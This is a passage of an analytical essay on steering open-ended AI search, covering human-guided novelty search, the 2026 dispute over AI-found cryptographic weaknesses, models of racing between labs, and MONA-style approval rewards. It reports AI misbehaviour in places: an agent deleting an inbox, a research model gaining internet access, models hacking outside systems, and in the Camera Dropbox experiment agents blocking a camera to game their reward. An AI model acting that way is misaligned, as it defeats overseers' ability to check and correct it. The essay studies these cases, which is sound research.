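| Automatic reward for following the right path | 22,594 | 26,954 |

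Human choices made novelty search about three times as efficient in the medium maze and more than four times as efficient in the hard one. Novelty search also reduced the average number of operations people needed in the hard maze from 1,180 to 32. A search that rewarded only closeness to the goal solved the hard maze in four of 30 runs.

The people had an advantage because they could see the maze and the robots couldn't. The last row of the table is a check on this, because it shows what happened when Woolley and Stanley gave the automatic search the correct route as waypoints. It still did much worse than the people using novelty search. Knowing the route therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, although people may use that knowledge more flexibly than a formula does. Results also varied widely between runs, and all six people already knew about evolutionary algorithms.

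Human steering visibly narrowed the search, and far fewer robots ended up in the dead ends. This did no harm because the aim was to get out of the maze. In an open-ended search, something in a dead end might turn out to be interesting, and the experiment had no way to count such finds.

People can also contribute by changing the problem instead of choosing among results. In *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions* (2026), an expert restated a geometry problem in a more structured form, and a learned search then exceeded a known lower bound. The strongest fully automated construction came from a search with controls that maintained variety, so variety did help in this case.

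Newer tools let experts intervene while a language model evolves programs. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lets users suggest changes, merge programs or ban a line of development. In a study with 12 participants, the tool improved their understanding of the search and reduced mental workload compared with an existing interface. These benefits could help people steer well, but they don't establish that steering leads to more or better discoveries.

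### Choosing a realistic comparison

Whether steering reduces discovery depends on what it is compared with. In the Picbreeder replication, the model overseer produced more recognisable images than entirely random selection, with no measurable loss of variety. It produced less variety than the same model making a quarter of its selections at random, with no measurable gain in recall. In the mazes, human steering found solutions much faster than novelty search alone, but people did worse without novelty search than with it.

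A search with no selection is rarely a serious alternative, because most of what it produces is worthless. Gangloff mentions the "British Museum algorithm", an early baseline for automated reasoning that would eventually list every theorem provable from the axioms. Almost nothing on the list would be mathematics that anyone cared about.

The choice of comparison is especially important because people's attention is limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsteered search produces 10,000 artifacts, 100 of them valuable, and a steered search produces 1,000, 50 of them valuable. If people have time to examine only 200 artifacts from each search, chosen at random, they will find, on average, two valuable ones in the unsteered search and ten in the steered search. If an automatic test could check every artifact, as a proof checker can check whether a proof is correct, steering would lose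 50 discoveries.

A realistic comparison would therefore give each search the same amount of computing and human attention, and would include searches with several overseers or some random choices. It would also need to keep a sample of the rejected artifacts for people to judge again years later, when their value may be clearer.

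## Who bears the cost of narrowing, and who bears the risk of not narrowing

Limiting where an AI system explores, such as by steering a company's drug search towards compounds its chemists understand, can prevent harms but also lose discoveries. The people who would have benefited from those discoveries are often not the people who would have been harmed, and few in either group can influence which region is approved.

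| Party | What narrowing costs them | What it saves them | Their say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Drugs it could have sold | Lawsuits, bad publicity, checking | Sets the approved region |
| Customers | Better or cheaper drugs | Unpleasant surprises | Can buy elsewhere |
| People a missed drug would have cured | Their health | Nothing to do with that drug | None |
| People whom a harmful compound would have poisoned | Little | Their health or lives | Mostly through the law, often too late |
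| People whose needs the chemists overlook | Drugs for those needs | The same protection as everyone else | None, unless the company asks them |

One person can belong to several rows of the table. Customers have less influence than it suggests, because they can compare the drugs on sale but not a drug that the search never produced.

### Invisible losses and other people's harms

When an AI causes harm, someone can usually complain. When an OpenClaw agent started deleting a person's inbox, that person knew at once. But during the 80 years that Erdős's unit distance conjecture stood, nobody could have complained about the missing counterexample. If an overseer rejects a valuable artifact, the only record may be a line in a log.

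Overseers who have to answer for their mistakes will therefore tend to be too cautious. In the earlier example, overseer A prevented 18 harms but also 30 discoveries, so narrowing was worthwhile if one harm outweighed about 1.7 discoveries. Suppose people blame the overseer for every harm, but only one in ten of the lost discoveries ever comes to light. The overseer then weighs 18 harms against 3 discoveries and prefers narrowing whenever a harm outweighs about 0.17 of a discovery. If a harm is in fact equivalent to between 0.17 and 1.7 discoveries, narrowing protects the overseer's reputation but leaves people in general worse off.

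A developer's finances can have the opposite effect. Let *a* be the share of a discovery's value that the developer keeps, *b* the share of a harm that it pays for, and *h* the damage done by one harm, measured in discoveries. Narrowing is profitable for the developer when

$$18\,b\,h > 30\,a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad h > \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{30}{18}$$

If the developer keeps 30% of the value but pays for only 5% of the harm, *a*/*b* is 6 and the threshold rises from about 1.7 to 10. When *h* is 10, even the steered search is no longer worthwhile for society, because its 2 remaining harms cancel out its 20 discoveries. The developer would still profit from it until *h* reached 60.

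The bias comes from the ratio of the two shares. A developer that kept 5% of the value and paid for 5% of the harm would choose the right threshold. Liability law can raise *b*, but only if the people harmed can show where an artifact came from. Sheth and colleagues expect this to be difficult for open-ended systems, which keep adapting and can greatly amplify small early differences.

The two biases can offset each other. If the developer also notices only a tenth of the discoveries it loses, its threshold falls from 10 to 1, which is fairly close to 1.7. This near match depends entirely on the invented numbers. In practice, the bias toward caution probably dominates where a harm would be sudden and easy to trace, and the bias toward boldness where the damage would be slow or spread over many people.

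### Whose tastes count

People whose tastes differ from the majority's can lose out even if every overseer is conscientious. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer artifact A and 30 prefer artifact B. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, a reward model fits these votes best by placing A's reward above B's by

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The model then predicts the vote correctly, but an agent that maximises this reward will produce A every time, not 70% of the time. Everyone gets their way fairly often if a different 30 people lose each comparison, but if the same 30 always lose, the agent never makes what they want.

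The votes also don't record how much people care. If each of the 70 gains one unit from having A instead of B, and each of the 30 loses five, choosing A brings a total gain of 70 units and a total loss of 150.

Averaging does less harm where people mostly agree, as the mathematicians in Gangloff's study did, but it would still do some. A statistical model trained on one group's choices, such as those of the curators of theorem lists, always predicted another group's choices less well than a model trained on that other group. The gap was between 1.8 and 7.7 percentage points of correctly ranked pairs.

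The study also left out nearly everyone who isn't a mathematician. Gangloff acknowledges that agreement within one culture may only reflect what its members have learned to value together, and that scientists who use mathematics value it for what it lets them model, compute or predict. The language model in the study was asked to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, so engineers' needs didn't count even as a minority view. The choice of whom to ask can therefore exclude a preference before any averaging takes place.

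The same applies to the reward models behind commercial AI systems, where outsiders can rarely see who supplied the ratings. Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem, because a single model did a poor job of reproducing the spread of human opinion in the study by Mishra and colleagues.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, shows how these costs and risks fall on people. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two older methods, protect most of today's web traffic. Organisations are gradually replacing them with post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand future quantum computers.

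In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, and the company published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was still choosing its new standards, and those that survived attacks by AI would deserve more confidence.

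Later findings did affect cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The NSA, the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, and two other government bodies had given a similar assessment three days earlier. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the labs haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

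By then the NSA had reportedly asked for a pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the original newspaper story, says the agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this work and leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who say Google also paused. One of them says Anthropic's work has been on hold since October. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the labs agreed to one. Anthropic published other cryptographic results on 30 November, so any pause didn't stop all publication.

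The NSA is also considering lasting rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

Officials narrowed exploration here by asking companies to stop a specific line of research, rather than through a trained preference in the models. The companies say they are also strengthening safeguards in their models, which may involve training, but they don't explain how. Because the request is explicit, cryptographers know which subject is off limits and can protest, and officials can lift the pause. If a reward model had instead learned to treat code-breaking as uninteresting, a search might have drifted away from it without anyone noticing.

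### Who gains and who loses

Open publication works well for methods that aren't yet in use. After the July attacks, other cryptographers could check the results, and future users could avoid a weak standard. But if the cryptography were already in use, attackers would learn of a weakness on the same day as defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI know more about the new weaknesses than almost anyone, yet they don't expect to finish upgrading their own systems until the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money or expertise would probably be exposed for longer.

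*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) proposes continuing the research but disclosing dangerous results carefully. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, argues that a cryptographic system earns confidence by surviving scrutiny, not by avoiding attack. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few labs, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which she discloses in the article. Her proposal would limit communication but not research, whereas the directed society imagined by Ecoffet and colleagues limited both. The joint statement cites her argument, and the companies have restricted access to their findings and withheld their methods.

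Careful disclosure benefits insiders first, because they know what to replace, while outsiders have to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes this guessing. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, named no affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems out of service. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value after the government's announcement, so its owners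 lost money without learning exactly what was wrong.

Partial disclosure can help attackers too. Knowing that a weakness exists, and roughly where, makes it easier to find, just as "look for a counterexample" would have been a useful hint about Erdős's conjecture.

Whether a pause protects the public depends largely on whether attackers would find the weaknesses anyway. Suppose replacing a system takes 24 months and a hostile government will discover a weakness in it 18 months from now. If defenders discover it today, they finish the replacement six months too late. If a pause delays their discovery by a year, they finish 18 months too late. But if the hostile government would need ten years on its own, defenders finish in time either way, and the main danger is that it steals their work. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared this kind of theft by China.

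Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. This supports Goldwasser's argument, although the companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. Her argument is weaker for a discovery that only a few unreleased models could make. In that case, a lab with poor security might give an attacker something they could not have obtained otherwise.

The people who lose from a pause are unusually easy to identify. According to Geo News, researchers at the labs and outside cryptographers are frustrated, and one source put the delay at Anthropic at nearly two months. The US government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it. If the rules take effect, American companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or keep them off the research. However, nobody can say which results the pause has prevented.

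The NSA would gain influence, and its interests are mixed. It helps protect government systems but also breaks codes, so it may have a use for a weakness that endangers everyone else. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, and kept quiet to exploit them, it turned what could have been a planned upgrade into a rushed one. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself. Soghoian wants people outside the national security establishment to take part in such decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide how this research proceeds.

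Some of the people most at risk have no say in these decisions. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Better encryption protects what people send after the upgrade, but not the copies an adversary already has. Many of the people whose messages were read would never find out, so they would be as hard to identify as the people who miss out on a discovery.

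## The argument that restraint hands the field to unsteered rivals

In the dispute over cryptography, Goldwasser doubted that slowing legitimate research would stop adversaries. Some critics of steering make a similar argument about AI in general. If a careful developer confines its search to an approved region, a less careful one may overtake it, and the dangerous search happens anyway. The argument has four premises: narrowing the search makes a developer less competitive, rivals can search without that limit, their search is more dangerous, and one developer's restraint doesn't lead others to adopt it.

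This argument partly conflicts with the complaint that steering loses discoveries. If rivals soon find whatever a careful developer misses, and publish or sell it, the developer loses money but the world loses little. The world misses the most discoveries when every developer narrows its search in the same way, but in that case no unsteered rivals exist. Anyone who makes both arguments also has to claim that rivals will misuse what they find or keep it to themselves.

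### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can lead developers to give up safety even though they all fear a disaster. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

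A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability usually decides the race, while a low μ means a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.

Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the enmity is 0.5, and each team knows the other's capability. If both choose complete safety, the leader wins and the follower gets 0.5. But the follower could overtake by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it. The leader would then cut its own safety slightly to regain the lead, the follower would cut again, and so on. To overtake, the follower's safety has to be at least 0.2 below the leader's level *s*, so overtaking is worthwhile as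 long as

$$s - 0.2 > (1 - 0.5)\,s, \quad \text{that is, as long as} \quad s > 0.4$$

The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. The leader wins, with a 60% risk of disaster. If the enmity were 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the risk would be 80%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race where μ is 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

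| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy, which this result may seem to favor, can interfere with the trust that agreements depend on.

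The model gives the competition argument only limited support. Suppose the leader in the two-team example commits to complete safety whatever the follower does, a case that Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. The follower then wins, but it no longer has to take large risks to do so. Its safety level is just under 0.8, so the risk of disaster is about 20% instead of 60%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader values this outcome at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as it would get by racing. At an enmity of 1, the leader values it at 0, compared with 0.2 for racing.

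The leader would find this commitment hard to keep, since a tiny cut in safety would put it back in front. The result also depends on the follower fearing a disaster as much as the leader does. A follower who didn't believe in the danger might take no precautions, and the risk of disaster would then be 100%. The competition argument is therefore much stronger when rivals don't believe in the danger than when they are merely ambitious.

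### What narrowing costs a competitor

A recent Chinese model suggests that a developer can restrict its AI and still do well. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. On 3 December it led the models with public weights on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

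However, Moonshot limited what the model learned from, not what it could explore, so the case is only indirect evidence about steering a search. The restriction may also have had little downside because it achieved little. A model that scores 81% is still good at hacking. And the ranking doesn't show how an unfiltered version would have done.

OpenAI's experience gives more support to the claim that restraint slows a developer down. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must also pass one review before staff can use them and another before release.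 OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

Cutting off the internet is a form of containment, which limits where a model can act but not what it may try there. A developer can therefore lose time to safety measures without narrowing its search. The pause also did not stop OpenAI from competing in other ways. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the company presented a large set of new products at its developer conference on 29 September, while the pause was in force.

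### Ineffable Intelligence

The best-known company trying to do without human guidance is Ineffable Intelligence, a London firm that wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo and co-wrote the essay that called human prejudgement a ceiling on discovery. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion.

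In a press release from Google Cloud (2026), which supplies its computing power, Ineffable says it wants to build a "superlearner" that endlessly discovers knowledge and skills "without relying on human data". The company expects this system to rediscover humanity's greatest inventions, including language and mathematics, and then go beyond them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, noted in June that the company had no product.

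A system that learns without human data can still need human approval. As Kahn explains, the person training the model still sets the reward. Silver and Sutton's essay proposed letting users' satisfaction adjust it. Ineffable's description of itself doesn't specify who will choose the rewards or whether people will check what the superlearner tries, so the search may still be steered, though in an unusual way.

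The description doesn't mention safety either, though a press release about computing infrastructure is an unlikely place for a safety plan. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), a post by Lightspeed, one of the venture capital firms that led the investment, praises Silver for thinking carefully about what it means to release such systems but describes no specific precautions. Lightspeed has a financial interest in the company, so its praise is weak evidence.

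Nothing in these accounts suggests that other developers' restraint prompted Silver to start the company. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) describes him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who had argued that no other method could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. Ineffable was incorporated in November 2025, ten months before OpenAI's pause in September 2026. Ineffable's investors give similar reasons for backing it. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, praises the aim of learning beyond human-generated data, and Lightspeed points out that human data, unlike experience, is finite.

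Other developers' reliance on human data may have left Ineffable an opening, but they relied on it because it worked, not out of caution. Silver would still have had reasons for his approach if they had steered their models less. Lightspeed invested in that approach, but it also expects the established labs, which refine their models against human judgement, to keep producing enormous value. It therefore doesn't regard relying on human approval as a losing strategy.

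### Whether the rivals are more dangerous

Byrnes warned that agents trained mainly on experience would be indifferent to people, but in the discussion of his essay he expected companies to fix the dishonesty of models like o3 soon and without new ideas, because feedback about lying is as easy to get as feedback about wrong answers in mathematics. His warning concerned future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much more central part. Ineffable intends to build such a system, so if Byrnes is right, its search could be more dangerous than its competitors'. But the prediction is about systems that nobody has yet shown to work.

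Developers that train their models on human approval have also had serious failures. Basu says 2026 has had the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. He cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A developer can steer its models towards what people like and still be careless about where they run. This makes it hard to apply the argument that the careful developer must win, because it isn't clear which developer is the careful one.

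### How far restraint spreads

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what happens when one lab slows down. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% risk.

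Labs race in this model partly because each bears only some of the danger that its speed adds, and partly because arriving first improves its chance of a commercial prize. At racing speed, if all the labs took a month longer, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. Gan attributes more than nine-tenths of the labs' unwillingness to accept such a delay to the contest for the prize, and the rest to impatience and the shared danger. This result is largely built into the model, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose the assumed racing speed. The 75% is also assumed, and comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

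In this model, if one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule for all labs. Gan cautions that rivals' reactions depend on how the prize works and need not reinforce restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the more pessimistic of two other models, considers a catastrophe that would ruin both sides whoever caused it. Waiting gives no protection against the other side's mistakes, so the fear of coming second dominates. If coming second seems infinitely bad, the rational choice is to drop every safeguard that slows development. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that coming second is infinitely bad, which fits companies poorly, since those that come second can often still sell their products.

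*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full racing. The firms have more reason to hold back when the danger is greater, when safety advances faster and when they are more patient. Yet in one version of the model, they may race even when safety can advance almost as fast as capability. Safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, but can't be relied on to end a race by itself.

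*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the player who chose it, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data didn't support the expectation that choices would differ between these groups or depend on participants' general attitudes to risk. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind mattered more.

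If that holds for developers, warning them about the danger may restrain them less than reassuring them that their rivals will hold back. But the risk in the experiment fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit competitors and bystanders. Players in a game also lack the investors, engineers and regulators who influence a company's decisions.

### Ways to make restraint general

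American policy has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, the one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

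The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still lead labs to do more safety work, but even if every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the risk from racing would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

Labs also need to know what their competitors have agreed to. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary framework from August under which the government can review frontier models. A developer that can't read the rules has little reason to trust that they restrain anyone else.

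Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how early and how firmly they would intervene:

| Proposal | Main feature | Effect on a race |
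|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Depends on how the regulator uses its power to block models |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Delays products, but labs could still race internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on the growth of capabilities | Could slow all American labs together |

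The incident behind OpenAI's pause involved a research model, so control over releases would not have prevented it. The SAFE AI Act would cover more of a company's internal work, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and by then the race in Gan's scenario would be over.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Each developer would then have more reason to narrow its search, and one that did would lose less ground to competitors because they would face the same incentive. The law would have less effect on a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights and has no assets in the United States.

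Reaching those developers requires agreement between countries. In November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law.

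People can keep control of an AI system without confining it to ideas they already understand. Under the compact, a country might let a system search freely in a closed simulation as long as people could stop it and inspect the results. This may be how Britain reconciles the proposal with its investment in Ineffable. But without a limit on speed or a way to verify compliance, the compact might change the race as little as the White House Accord.

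*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement that wants an agreement to slow AI development itself. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, but Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

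In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. But real labs publish late and keep some research private. Immediate publication would also be reckless for some findings, such as weaknesses in cryptography that people still rely on.

Customers can reward some kinds of restraint even when no law requires it. They notice when an assistant deletes their email, so a developer that steers its models towards reliable behaviour may gain business. They are much less likely to pay for precautions that protect strangers, and investors may not insist on them either. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

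### Responding to a reckless rival

Even if none of these measures succeeds, a rival's recklessness doesn't by itself justify copying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's system has a 10% risk of causing a disaster, a reckless rival's has a 30% risk, and the careful developer has a 40% chance of finishing first. The total risk is

$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 22\%$$

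If the developer drops its steering, its own risk rises to 20% and its chance of finishing first rises to 60%. The total becomes

$$0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 24\%$$

The developer wins more often, but the world is less safe. Dropping the steering would lower the total risk only if it raised the developer's chance of winning above 80%. The rival may also respond by taking more risks. If its risk rises from 30% to 35%, the total risk reaches 26%.

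The model by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates the same difficulty. A leader with a capability of 0.8 can beat a follower at 0.6 who takes no precautions, but only by lowering its own safety below 0.2. That would replace the certain disaster of the follower winning with a risk of more than 80%. With a much larger lead, it could win safely without copying the follower, so the case for matching a reckless rival is weakest when the careful developer is well ahead. When the two are close, matching the rival means giving up most of the safety that made winning worthwhile.

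Every competitor can use the same excuse. A rival may consider the supposedly careful developer the reckless one, especially if it sees that developer abandoning its safeguards.

Moving fast can strengthen the rivals a developer fears. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes an interview with Christiano, who helped develop the method of learning rewards from human preferences and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking in a personal capacity, Christiano argued that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while AI was improving rapidly, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

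## Whether the tradeoff can be tuned

A developer can choose a level of control between steering a search completely and leaving it alone. Farquhar and colleagues describe these choices as a Pareto frontier, on which any gain in novel excellence weakens the evidence that the agent's actions do good. Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that open-ended systems face an "Impossible Triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

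### The frontier and the triangle

Sheth and colleagues assert the triangle without proving it. They illustrate it with the agent software OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures are consistent with the claim, but without a slower or less inventive project for comparison, they don't show that speed or novelty caused the vulnerabilities.

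The claim is false as a general law. In the earlier example, overseers A and B approved the same number of valuable candidates, but A approved fewer harmful ones. Replacing B with A makes the search safer without slowing it down or losing any discoveries. The triangle can hold only for a search that already makes the best use of its overseers.

A weaker version follows from two assumptions: overseers have limited time, and unfamiliar artifacts take longer to check. If a system produces *v* artifacts an hour, each takes *c* minutes to check, and the overseers have *K* minutes of working time per hour between them, they can check everything only if

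$$v \times c \le K$$

If an overseer takes 2 minutes to check a familiar artifact and 10 minutes to check an unfamiliar one, they can check 30 familiar artifacts an hour but only 6 unfamiliar ones. A system that produces 30 unfamiliar artifacts an hour would leave 24 of them unchecked. The developer would then have to slow the system down, restrict it to familiar artifacts or accept the unchecked ones. Hiring more overseers or building a reliable automatic checker would allow more artifacts to be checked, so the tradeoff is not fixed.

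The frontier that Farquhar and colleagues describe can move too. They prove that if the overseer's approval matches the future reward an optimal strategy would earn, MONA's agent learns an optimal strategy despite its short-sighted training. If the approval matches the future reward an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert. The reward MONA loses therefore comes from the overseer's limited foresight. However, the proofs measure performance by the given reward, so they offer no protection if that reward is flawed.

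### A longer planning horizon

A developer can choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning by counting the rewards of the next *M* steps. With the steps renumbered so that *M* = 1 gives MONA, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M-1} r_{i+M-1} + r^A_{i+M-1}$$

where the last term is the overseer's approval of the final step counted. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox, the simulation in which an agent could block a camera to earn extra reward.

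The agent moves around a small grid, usually four by four, and pushes boxes. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

Suppose the intended solution takes 5 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and the hack earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Without approval reward, an agent that plans fewer than 5 steps ahead has no reason to start pushing, one that plans 5 to 19 steps ahead finds the intended solution, and one that plans 20 steps ahead chooses the hack. A good approval reward lets even an agent that plans one step ahead solve the task, because the overseer supplies the foresight.

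The experiment broadly followed this pattern. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted, and agents with longer horizons increasingly blocked the camera. The researchers then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking.

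Agents with no approval reward needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. A developer who doubts the overseer's foresight therefore can't assume that more approval is safer.

The safe range also depended on how hard the hack was. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan without learning to hack. The researchers could find the range because they had designed the hack. A developer who doesn't know which hacks exist has to estimate the length of the shortest one, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend doing so conservatively.

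A shorter horizon is not guaranteed to be safer, nor a longer one more capable. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an agent that plans one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that plans two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent chooses a path that looks better after two steps but leads to a very bad third step.

When the horizon is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still influence the agent indirectly. They don't count towards the present action, but they affect how the agent learns to act at the next step, which changes what the present action is worth. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be milder than direct optimisation but hard to predict.

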